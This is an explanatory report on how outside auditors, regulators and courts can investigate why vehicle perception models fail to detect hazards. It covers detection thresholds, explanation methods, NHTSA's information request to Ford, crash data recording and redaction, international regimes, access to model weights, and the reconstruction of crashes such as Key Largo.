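# Auditing Vehicle Perception Models with Internal Explanations

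## How a vehicle perceives the road and what counts as an explanation

Auditing a vehicle perception model means finding out, from outside the company that built it, why a car's software did or did not register something on the road. A perception model is the learned part of a driving system that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. When a car under software control hits a parked fire engine or a stopped car, investigators want to know what that description contained. Crash records and track tests can show that the vehicle failed to brake. An internal explanation is an attempt to explain that failure using the system's own records, computations, learned features or generated words.

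The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines the two levels of automation that matter here. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully and continuously engaged and is supposed to catch what the software misses. A Level 4 system does all the driving in certain circumstances, and nobody on board needs to be ready to take over. The boundary is less clear in practice. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes supervised products, sometimes marketed as "L2++", that drive an entire city trip while the person behind the wheel only watches.

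### One frame, from camera to brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 48 km/h towards another car that has stopped in its lane. In the traditional design, separate modules handle this in sequence. The perception module draws boxes around objects and passes them to a prediction module, which forecasts where the objects will go. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

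Perception starts with the sensors. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis with lidar, cameras and radar, gives the usual case for using several kinds of sensor in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026): lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and colours, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust. Tesla relies on cameras alone for its robotaxis.

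The camera frame goes to an object detector, a perception model that names and locates each object. Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that detection is rarely used alone, since obstacle avoidance and path planning depend on it. For each candidate object, the detector outputs a box, a class such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means stronger support for the detection. The score is usually not a probability, so detections scored 0.55 can be correct far more or far less than 55% of the time.

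Suppose the detector puts a box around the stopped car with a score of 0.55. The software passes the box to later modules if the detection threshold is 0.5, but deletes it if the threshold is 0.6, in which case those modules receive no sign of a car from this detector. The network does the same computation either way, so an investigator who finds no car in the planner's input cannot yet conclude that the network failed to respond to one.

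Thresholds vary considerably in practice. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the documentation of an open-source driving system, lists 0.2 for one of its camera detectors and 0.35 for its standard lidar detector. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST used 0.20 for stop signs and set every lower score to zero. Anyone reconstructing a failure from the resulting data can't distinguish a sign that scored 0.19 from one that drew no response.

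A very low detection threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, which make cars brake for nothing. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this trade-off in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, using a public detector that they left unchanged. They aimed to miss no more than 20% of objects. A threshold tuned on clear days missed 28–36% at night, and lowering it enough to get back to 20% resulted in between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. They also give a rule for choosing the threshold. If a designer will accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, the system should keep a detection whenever its probability of being real is at least 1/(1+λ). Accepting nine false alarms per avoided miss gives a threshold of 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 would mean that the designer considers a false alarm worse than a miss, though this reading works only for calibrated probabilities, not raw scores.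 In either case, somebody chose the threshold, and an auditor can ask for the reasons.

Detectors often produce several overlapping boxes for one car. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much, but it can occasionally delete the box for a real second vehicle. Some designs don't use this step, including DETR, one of the detector families in the NIST study.

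A tracker then links detections across frames into one object with a position and a speed. In Autoware, the tracker predicts where each known object should be, matches new detections to those predictions, updates the matched objects, drops stale ones and starts new ones. It publishes the result ten times a second. The tracker can hide a detector's errors as well as add its own. If the detector misses the stopped car for a single frame, the tracker can keep tracking it from earlier detections, but it can't track a car that has never produced a usable detection.

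Radar data can be combined with other sensor data at different stages. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes late fusion, in which camera, lidar and radar each produce separate detections before the system combines them. Software has to work out which radar return belongs to which camera box. NVIDIA's software does this by comparing position, velocity, time to collision, direction and detection history, according to *DRIVE Labs*. It then weighs the matched signals by their uncertainty. A wrong match, or a rule that gives one sensor too little weight, can undo a correct detection.

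The planner may receive more than a list of objects. Autoware also sends it the lidar points that belong to obstacles, whether or not a detector has identified them. If the detector misses a car, the planner may therefore still receive lidar points from it, and an auditor who checks only the object list would wrongly conclude that the planner had no data about the car.

Detection must also come early enough for the vehicle to stop. Vassilev and colleagues compute stopping distance as the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance, s·r/3.6 + s²/(250f), where s is speed in km/h, r is reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. If the stopped car first clears the detection threshold at 40 metres, the detection is early enough for a comfortable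 stop on a dry road but too late for one on a wet road.

### When the stages merge

An outsider can inspect the system at every handover in this chain. An end-to-end driving model, which is one network trained to go from sensor data to a planned path, removes many of these handovers. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) illustrates the change with a diagram in which a single learned module replaces several connected ones. Such a model may have neither the box with its 0.55 nor the threshold. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla made this switch in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) explain that without the interfaces, engineers can no longer test module by module and have to debug by repeatedly adding new data and retraining,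 largely by guesswork.

However, the label "end-to-end" covers very different systems. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that many influential models keep structured intermediate products, such as maps of occupied space or representations of individual objects. These models are end-to-end because all their parts are trained to serve the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained model that still outputs objects and road elements, which a separate onboard check can use. Waymo has a commercial interest in presenting this design as the safe middle way, but it does at least give an auditor a list of objects to read.

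The components in Waymo's model exchange embeddings as well as the object list, so the list should be interpreted with some caution. Embeddings are long strings of learned numbers with no fixed meaning for people. A stopped car on the list shows that the model registered it, but not that the planned path depended on that entry. That dependence is harder to establish in a jointly trained model.

### Four kinds of internal explanation

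In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) call a system traceable only if an external auditor can follow the causal chain of a decision from input to output. No system that relies on a black box meets this definition, which rules out essentially every modern perception model. Explainability is a weaker requirement, because the system only has to produce an explanation alongside its output, and that explanation may not accurately reflect what produced the decision. Explainability therefore leaves open the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed.

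Internal explanations come in four kinds, which differ in the question they answer and in what the auditor needs access to. Weights are the learned numbers that define a network. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can inspect every step of the network's arithmetic.

| Kind | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded internal states | What did the system perceive? | Vehicle logs, or the model's outputs on a replayed recording |
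| Attribution maps | Where in the image did the evidence lie? | Outputs on altered images for some methods, weights for others |
| Concepts and features | What had the network learned to represent? | Weights, plus many driving scenes to run through the model |
| Generated words | What reason does the model's text give? | Outputs only, from a model that produces text |

The simplest kind of explanation is a record of the system's states: boxes, scores, tracks and the planner's inputs. If the vehicle stored scores from before it applied the threshold, these records would show whether the threshold removed the stopped car. They would not show why the car's score was 0.55 rather than 0.9.

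An attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap) addresses that question by marking how much each region of the image contributed to the score. Some methods cover or blur parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Others work backwards through the network's calculations. The map might highlight the stopped car's rear window or the road surface next to it. Motzkus and Bernhard object that such maps show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. A highlighted rear window is compatible with several quite different internal processes. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn against treating importance as causation.

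Concept methods look for concepts inside the network, which are patterns in its internal activity that people can name, such as "car ahead". Single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, so Motzkus and Bernhard train a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that represents the internal activity using only a few of its many features at a time. They can then suppress one feature and see whether the planned path changes. This kind of deliberate change, called an intervention, gives much better evidence of cause than looking at a map does. Outsiders can do this kind of work least often, because manufacturers seldom share a network's weights.

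Explanations in generated text require the least access to the model. Some driving models contain a language model and can output a sentence with the planned path, such as one saying that the car is slowing for a stopped vehicle. That sentence is another output of the network. Kuznietsov and colleagues use the term "justifiability" for the ability to say why a decision was good without saying how the system reached it. A fluent sentence may offer no more than that.

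### Who is asking

An external auditor is anyone outside the manufacturer who examines the system. How useful an explanation is can vary greatly from one auditor to another.

NHTSA, which investigates defects and can seek recalls, has to establish that vehicles have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the agency's mandate as covering risk that arises from a vehicle's "design, construction, or performance". Under that wording, poor performance across a fleet could be enough, even without an explanation of how the network works internally. An explanation would help more with deciding which vehicles share the problem and whether a repair addresses it.

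The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and issues recommendations but cannot order recalls. It has to establish why a particular crash happened, considering the software alongside other possible causes, such as an inattentive driver. A court expert has the narrower task of establishing whether a fault in a particular vehicle caused a particular person's injury, and must explain the answer in terms a judge or jury can follow.

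Accredited assessors check whether a system meets a written standard, often before it goes on sale, so they may have to look for weaknesses without a crash to explain. Independent researchers need a result that others can repeat. They usually work on public models, and the difficult step is showing that a commercial system has the same weakness.

### One error or a failure mode

Crash investigators and court experts start from a single event, but a defect regulator needs a failure mode, meaning a repeatable kind of failure with stated conditions. Explaining one error does not establish a failure mode, because the cause may not recur. The stopped car may have scored 0.55 because of its hazard lights or because of a one-off pattern of glare on the lens.

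Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, define a systematic weakness precisely. They mark every object in a test set as 0 if the model handled it correctly and 1 if it did not, so the average is the overall error rate. A slice is a subset that a rule picks out, such as pedestrians who are more than 90% hidden. The model has a systematic weakness on a slice if the error rate there is significantly higher than the overall rate. The rule makes this informative, because we would learn nothing from simply gathering all the errors into one group with an error rate of 100%.

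Applying the rule requires labels, but large image collections seldom record which pedestrians are hidden or which cars have their lights on. Gannamaneni and colleagues use another AI model, CLIP, to generate these labels. CLIP makes mistakes, especially with dark or partly hidden figures. These mistakes can make a slice's measured error rate differ from the true one, so the researchers correct for them. An auditor who automatically sorts thousands of frames faces the same problem.

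Explanations of single cases are useful here mainly as a source of hypotheses. In a trial of *VISLIX* (2025), a tool that groups a vision model's errors, experts examined a car detector after the tool had sorted its test data into 13 slices. One expert noticed snow in some images and wanted to check whether it had harmed detection. This was the right next step, because snow in some failed images means little until someone compares how often the detector misses cars with and without it. If an attribution map for the stopped car centred on the hazard lights, the next step would be a similar comparison of many stopped cars with their hazard lights on and off, changing as little else as possible.

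A general finding does not by itself explain a particular crash either. If the comparison shows that hazard lights lower the detector's scores, a court expert still has to show that they did so in this crash, by editing the lights out of the frame in question and checking whether the score rises above the threshold.

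## Obtaining the evidence from the manufacturer

To edit the hazard lights out of a crash frame and score it again, an auditor needs the frame, the model and the software version that was running in the car. The manufacturer usually holds all three. How much of this an outsider can get depends largely on the country. In Europe, an authority examines evidence before a car goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the regulator, NHTSA, mostly asks questions afterwards. For example, on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the technical data behind Tesla's certification of the car, which has no steering wheel or pedals (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

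### From crash report to recall

NHTSA learns of many crashes through Standing General Order 2021-01. The third amendment, now in force, was issued in April 2025 and took effect on June 16, 2025. The duty to report lasts three years from the issue date. Companies must report a serious crash within five days if an automated system at Level 2 or above was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A crash counts as serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems at Level 3 and above, a tow-away also counts, and companies must report many lesser crashes monthly. The five days start when the company has notice of the crash, and even an unverified allegation or a news story counts as notice.

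These reports are brief. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA expected about 3,700 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,400 for automated systems, and estimated that each would take two hours of work, including one hour from an engineer. That is too short to diagnose a perception failure, and NHTSA does not expect a diagnosis. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that helps it decide where to look further. Some commenters wanted the reports independently verified, but the agency declined because verification would delay them and add to the burden. NHTSA is keeping the order unchanged while it plans a regulation to make the order permanent.

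A company can report only the crashes it knows about. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a synopsis of the NTSB's investigation of two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system, says that Ford's cars do not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. The board concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses some Level 2 crashes. Tesla, by contrast, has more equipped cars on the road and collects more real-time crash data than its rivals, according to the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, cited in Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which relays a Reuters report from the 2024 presidential transition. Tesla's high crash count is therefore partly a result of better reporting, and comparing manufacturers by raw totals would be a mistake.

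If the reports or owner complaints suggest a pattern, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation can open a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation. The office gathers information about incidents and sends the manufacturer questions, then either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, a closer study of the cause and the vehicles affected. In the BlueCruise case, NHTSA sent Ford a first set of questions in June 2024, upgraded the investigation in January 2025 and sent a second set in June 2025.

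A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it and provide a remedy. Most recalls happen this way, often during an investigation. If the manufacturer disputes that there is a defect, NHTSA can make an initial decision that one exists, hear the company's objections, and then order a recall. The company can contest the order in court.

### The questions NHTSA put to Ford

NHTSA can ask these questions under section 30166 of title 49 of the US Code, which lets it conduct any investigation it needs to enforce vehicle safety law. A company that fails to answer fully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

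NHTSA's letter of June 18, 2025, *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, contains 25 numbered requests. NHTSA defines the alleged defect purely by behaviour, as BlueCruise's failure to avoid or mitigate a crash with a vehicle or object ahead. The first ten requests cover the vehicles, their software versions, the miles driven with the system on, known crashes and design changes. Requests 11 to 14 cover detection and braking. Others concern the driver, including what Ford tells customers and how quickly people react when they have to take over.

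In Request 11, NHTSA asks how a car with BlueCruise engaged should behave as it approaches a hazard in its lane. It then wants a "detailed technical assessment" of how each of several factors changes that behaviour:

- the type of hazard, and whether it is moving or stationary
- the closing speed
- the amount of ambient light
- lit taillights and flashing hazard lights, if the hazard is a vehicle
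- the hazard's sideways position and angle, and the slope of the road

These are nearly the same slices that Gannamaneni and colleagues would test for systematic weaknesses. NHTSA does not prescribe a method, so Ford could answer with miss rates from labelled images, with track tests or with engineering judgement. Request 12 requires Ford to provide all the analysis, data and testing behind the answer, including drafts. If Ford wrote that taillights make little difference, NHTSA could see whether the claim came from thousands of night-time frames or a handful of runs on a test track.

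Request 13 is for a detailed description of the "software logic and/or algorithms" that detect and classify hazards, separately for each version. How much NHTSA learns from the answer depends on how Ford built the software. An engineer can quote a hand-written rule in full. For a learned detector, Ford could accurately describe the type of network, its classes and its detection threshold, but NHTSA would still not know why one stopped car scores 0.55 and another 0.9, because training produced that part of the logic and nobody at Ford wrote it down.

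Request 14 covers design choices that people made. NHTSA asks Ford for every design consideration that restricts braking according to the car's speed or the type of hazard, along with the engineering justification, the alternatives Ford considered and the reasons for any speed thresholds. BlueCruise's rule against responding to stationary objects at 62 mph or more is one such choice. When a written rule discards an object, the design documents explain the failure better than an attribution map could, because the network may have detected the object correctly.

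None of the 25 requests mentions model weights, attribution maps, learned features or confidence scores. NHTSA does not ask for training data by name or ask Ford to rerun the detector on footage from the crashes. The agency may have asked for more than this letter covers, because several requests update Ford's answers to the June 2024 questions.

The definition of "document" is broad enough to cover some of this material anyway, since it includes video recordings, data, program libraries and the inputs and outputs of data processing. Request 5 covers all documents related to each crash, so Ford would have to hand over logged detections if it had any. An attribution map that a Ford engineer had already made while studying the effect of taillights would fall under Request 12, but if nobody at Ford had made one, the letter would not require the company to do so. It is less clear whether the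 letter covers the weights. They might count as part of a program library, but the most relevant request, number 13, is for a description of the software and not for the software itself.

Section 30166 seems broad enough to cover a request for the model's weights or for a rerun of the model, so the gap seems to lie in what NHTSA chose to ask for. NHTSA may have left out the weights because they are of little use without the code, hardware and specialists to run them. A rerun by Ford would avoid that difficulty, so it is more surprising that the letter did not request one.

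### Information the car never stored

A legal demand cannot recover a detection that the vehicle did not record. In finding 13 of its March 2026 synopsis, the NTSB concludes that without federal recording requirements for Level 2 systems, critical information remains inconsistent and inaccessible to police, investigators, regulators and even automakers. This information includes whether the system was active, whether the driver or the car tried to avoid the crash, and "system hazard detection". In finding 14, the board attributes this to inaction by the Department of Transportation and NHTSA, which it says hinders crash investigation and defect oversight.

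To remedy this, the board now recommends that NHTSA amend its rule on event data recorders, the devices that save a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. New cars with Level 2 systems would have to record, at a minimum, whether the system was available, whether it was engaged, whether it rejected an attempt to engage it, the alerts it gave the driver, and system faults.

Hazard detection is not on that list, although finding 13 identifies it as missing. Recording faults would not fill the gap, because a fault is something like a blocked camera or a failed module. If a detector gave a stopped car a score of 0.3, the car's diagnostics would still show the detector working normally. A manufacturer could therefore record everything on the NTSB's minimum list and still leave investigators unable to tell whether the car had detected the vehicle it hit.

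Even this modest version faces resistance. The board classified the response to the recommendation as unacceptable on the day it issued the recommendation. It also closed three related recommendations from 2017, on defining, capturing and reporting data from automated control systems, with the same classification.

NHTSA's December 2024 recorder rule lengthened the pre-crash record from five seconds, sampled twice a second, to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second. An amended version took effect in June 2026, and *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash Data Protocols* (Haling, 2026) gives a phase-in from September 2028 to September 2031. The longer record will describe the car's speed, braking and steering much more fully. But 20 seconds without braking could mean that the detector missed the car ahead, that the tracker dropped it, or that a rule made the planner ignore it.

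### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, after removing personal details and whatever the company claims as confidential business information. Companies can make that claim for only three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for), and the narrative. They must support each claim, and NHTSA can reject it. The agency announces in advance that it will publish everything else on the form, because a 2019 Supreme Court decision tied confidentiality partly to whether the government had promised it.

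The exception covers only three fields, but they contain most of what an outside researcher would want. The narrative is where a company would naturally describe what the software did, and without the software version, nobody can group crashes by the model that was running.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 illustrate what is lost when a manufacturer redacts its crash reports. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes Teslas that stopped on freeways in Arizona and Florida before other vehicles hit them. In the Florida report, Tesla listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. It blacked out all three fields it was permitted to redact, so readers cannot tell whether the car was using Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving. TechRadar mentions that the software may have braked for an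 obstacle that did not exist, or stopped the car because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill. An auditor with the car's internal records could probably tell quickly which happened by checking whether the planner received an object ahead or an alert from the driver monitor.

Redaction on this scale appears to be Tesla's general practice. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* states that Tesla withheld the narrative in 99.9% of 3,763 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld essentially none. Artvoice does not show how it arrived at those figures, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. The pattern has continued, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same complaint about redacted records in November.

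NHTSA receives the unredacted reports, but researchers, journalists, crash victims and state governments do not. NHTSA says federal law bars it from sharing confidential material even with the states. The same restriction applies to investigation files. In its letter to Ford, NHTSA says it does not normally accept redactions within documents, but Ford can submit a complete confidential version together with a redacted public one. Ford may therefore answer questions about detection logic thoroughly without anyone outside the agency being able to check the answers.

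Even the fields left open contain errors. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash data page that, under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as fully automated ones, and the reverse. The agency is working with the companies to correct the reports.

### Powers outside the United States

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, with identical requirements under two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* says they are expected to take effect in January 2027. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the rest. The United States, China and Canada are outside that agreement and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. Neither version covers driver assistance, so neither would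 apply to a BlueCruise crash. The earlier UN Regulation 171 covers assistance systems in countries that apply it.

The new rules depend mainly on auditing the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of the forum's session reports, records a co-chair explaining that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the car detects stopped vehicles at night early enough to brake. The argument would be that the test scenarios represent the roads where the car will drive, and the evidence would be the test results. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must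 also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. This matters for perception in particular, because a detector may recognise a simulated taillight more easily than a real one in the rain.

An assessor can challenge any step in such a safety case without examining the network's internals. The case can be complete without internal explanations, though a manufacturer could offer them as part of its evidence and a demanding assessor might ask for them.

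The UN rules on recording go further than the NTSB's list. Vehicles must store safety-relevant data, and an amendment to the draft global text, published by GlobalAutoRegs, makes visual images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. A car at 48 km/h travels about 93 metres in seven seconds, well over the 51 metres it needs to stop on a wet road. Investigators would therefore have the frames in which the detector should have made a timely detection, but not its scores for those frames.

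The European Union approves each type of vehicle before sale, and its framework law, Regulation 2018/858, incorporates UN regulations into that system (European Commission, 2025). The same law gives approval authorities, and the technical services that test for them, access to the software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work. It does not mention weights, but a trained network is hard to exclude from "software". As written, this is the clearest right to inspect a model in any of these regimes, but the results are rarely made public. Popa (2026) notes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch file is sealed too.

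Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to appoint separate inspectors to understand incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles and reduce the risk of more, without assigning blame. The inspectors can demand information, enter premises and seize evidence. The Act also makes it a crime for the companies behind these vehicles to withhold safety information or give false answers. Driver assistance is again outside the scheme. The government has been planning to have the scheme fully running only in the second half of 2027.

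China is writing mandatory standards in addition to the UN text. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that these standards will contain more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. A national standard for data recorders in automated vehicles, GB 44497-2024, already applies.

The US federal government has been inconsistent about moving in the same direction. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles, in June 2026. A month later, the agency exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight safety standards. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the exemption's terms let NHTSA issue and update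 authorisations for how the vehicles operate. The transport secretary has also asked Congress to require safety management systems, in a letter quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

| Regime | Power | Evidence obtained | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash reports | Compulsory reports, with penalties | Engagement, movement, severity, narrative | None |
| NHTSA information request | Compulsory answers, with penalties | Documents, tests, descriptions of the software | Not requested from Ford; the statute seems broad enough |
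| NTSB investigation | Subpoena; recommendations only | Whatever the car and company recorded | No routine access |
| UN rules for automated driving | Approval under the 1958 agreement | Safety case, audits, monitoring reports, images | Up to the assessor and national law |
| EU type approval | Approval before sale | Documentation and tests | Right to necessary software and algorithms |
| UK inspectors | Entry, seizure, compulsory information | Incident evidence | Not named in the Act |
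| China | Mandatory national standards | Recorder data; further requirements in preparation | Not yet settled |

### Do auditors need the weights?

The best-known argument for deeper access, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), comes from outside the car industry. The paper sorts access by what the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only feed in inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. The paper argues that tests on outputs alone reveal little about how a system handles untested inputs, do not let an auditor study its components separately, and give developers little help with repairs. It adds that explanations computed only from outputs are often unreliable.

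Under this scheme, NHTSA's position in the Ford case is odd. The agency asked for a great deal of outside-the-box material but did not ask for white-box access, or for black-box access to the detector. NHTSA can drive a Mustang Mach-E at a dummy car on a track, but that tests the camera, detector, tracker, planner and brakes all at once.

Manufacturers have two serious objections to sharing weights. The first is commercial. Weights take years of data collection and training to produce, and a rival with a copy would have much of the product. If the weights leaked, a court could not make them secret again. The model may also belong partly to a supplier, and NHTSA addresses its crash-reporting order to component and software companies such as Mobileye and NVIDIA as well as to carmakers. The second objection is security. Someone with the weights can calculate which small changes to a scene, such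 as a printed pattern on a vehicle, would make the detector miss that vehicle, and the attack might then work on every car with the same software.

The commercial objection to publishing a model's weights is strong, but it applies much less to letting a regulator inspect them. NHTSA already receives confidential files and has procedures for protecting them. Casper and colleagues propose further safeguards, including inspection at a secure site, legal duties of confidentiality, and remote tools that let an auditor run calculations on a model without downloading it. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already allows something similar. The manufacturer may keep its confidential analysis on its own premises if the approval authority can inspect it there. The security objection also applies mainly to copies taken off the manufacturer's premises. Secrecy offers only partial protection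 anyway, because attacks designed on one model often work on another.

Much of the dispute is about full copies of weights, which many audit questions don't require. Without releasing any weights, Ford could have run the crash footage through the detector and given NHTSA the scores from before the threshold was applied. It could also have run images that NHTSA had altered, with taillights switched off or hazard lights removed, and returned the new scores. These results would have answered much of Request 11 directly and provided the outputs needed for attribution methods that work by covering parts of an image. Casper and colleagues' doubts about output-only explanations would still apply to the resulting attribution maps, but much less to a comparison of scores with the lights on and off.

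Finding or suppressing a learned feature, such as one for "stationary vehicle", requires white-box access. So does checking whether a repair changed how the detector handles stopped cars in general or only taught it the cases in the test set.

Under all of these arrangements, as with documents alone, the auditor must trust that the model on the manufacturer's computer is the one that was in the car. An investigator could settle this by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the software from the crashed vehicle with that of the manufacturer's copy, provided the manufacturer still has that version. Carmakers now replace software over the air, sometimes within weeks, so an investigator who waits until the engineering analysis to request the old model may find that no car on the road still runs it.

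## Reconstructing what the vehicle perceived before a crash

Investigators who have a vehicle's data still have to work out what its software registered in the seconds before the impact. They can use playback, which displays the detections, tracks and plans that the car stored at the time. They can also do a rerun, which feeds the stored sensor data through the same version of the software. A rerun can recover values the car never stored, such as the score of a discarded detection, but it is much harder to do properly. The published accounts of three well-known crashes, in Key Largo, Tempe and San Francisco, all rely on playback.

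### Recovering the record

The Key Largo case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, nearly went to trial without the record. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a young couple beside their parked truck. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

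The car had saved what Tesla calls a collision snapshot, which includes what its cameras detected. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla within moments of the crash and marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the data. In 2024 their lawyers got the Autopilot computer back from the Florida Highway Patrol, and Tesla proposed switching it on to see what was on it. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer testified that this would put the snapshot at risk, because powering up the unit starts automatic processes that can include software updates. A hacker known as greentheonly worked from a forensic copy instead and found the key data within minutes. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

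Any auditor with a damaged computer should likewise copy the storage first and work only on the copy. This may not be enough for newer Teslas, since greentheonly says tighter controls would now prevent him from extracting the data.

The jury watched a video made from the recovered data. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also plans a path straight through the parked truck. The detector had therefore registered the vehicle and the pedestrian, and the failure came later, in tracking, in planning or in the rules for when Autopilot brakes. The press account of the video does not make clear which.

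Both sides thought the video helped them. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee had plenty of time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him the road was ending. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. By the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, braking from that speed takes about 180 feet (55 metres) on dry asphalt, so full braking at the first detection would have almost stopped the car in time. A person who needed a second to react could not have slowed the car as much from there. Tesla's argument therefore depends on what an attentive driver could have seen from farther back, which the detection distances do not measure.

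In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay for recovering it. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Curley (2026) reported on November 9 in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the company was still asking the court to throw out the verdict.

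### Putting the records on one clock

A car's cameras, lidar, radar and brake modules may run on separate clocks that disagree. Their time stamps can also differ in whether they mark when the sensor captured the data, when the computer received it, or when the software finished processing it. A lidar that spins ten times a second takes a tenth of a second for each sweep, so a single frame combines older and newer points. At 48 km/h, a car moves 1.3 metres in that time.

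Investigators align the records using events that appear in more than one of them. Hard braking, for example, appears as a command in the software log, a drop in wheel speed in the brake module's data, and a dip in the camera image. One shared event gives the offset between two clocks, and a second, some minutes away, shows whether one clock runs faster than the other.

In the Tempe case, the Volvo's factory-fitted modules stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. The NTSB compared this data with the log from the automated driving system Uber had installed and found the vehicle's motion consistent in both. It could not check the detections this way, because only Uber's log recorded them.

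### Rerunning the software

To rerun the system faithfully, investigators need the exact software build with its weights and settings, the calibration of each sensor, any map the system used, and the sensor data in the form the network received. Compressed dashcam video is a poor substitute because compression removes faint detail and can shift a score. The recording must also start well before the crash. If the rerun starts three seconds before impact, the tracker starts with an empty list, but in the car it might already have been following the object for ten seconds.

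The result can differ from the original run even when investigators have all of this. Many programs run in parallel in a car, and the tracker uses whichever detections have arrived when it updates. A detection might arrive late on the car's busy computer but on time on a faster laboratory machine. Graphics processors can also add the same numbers in a different order between runs, which changes the rounding. The effect is normally tiny. If the threshold is 0.6, it would not matter for a detection that scored 0.9, but it could push a score of almost exactly 0.6 across the threshold.

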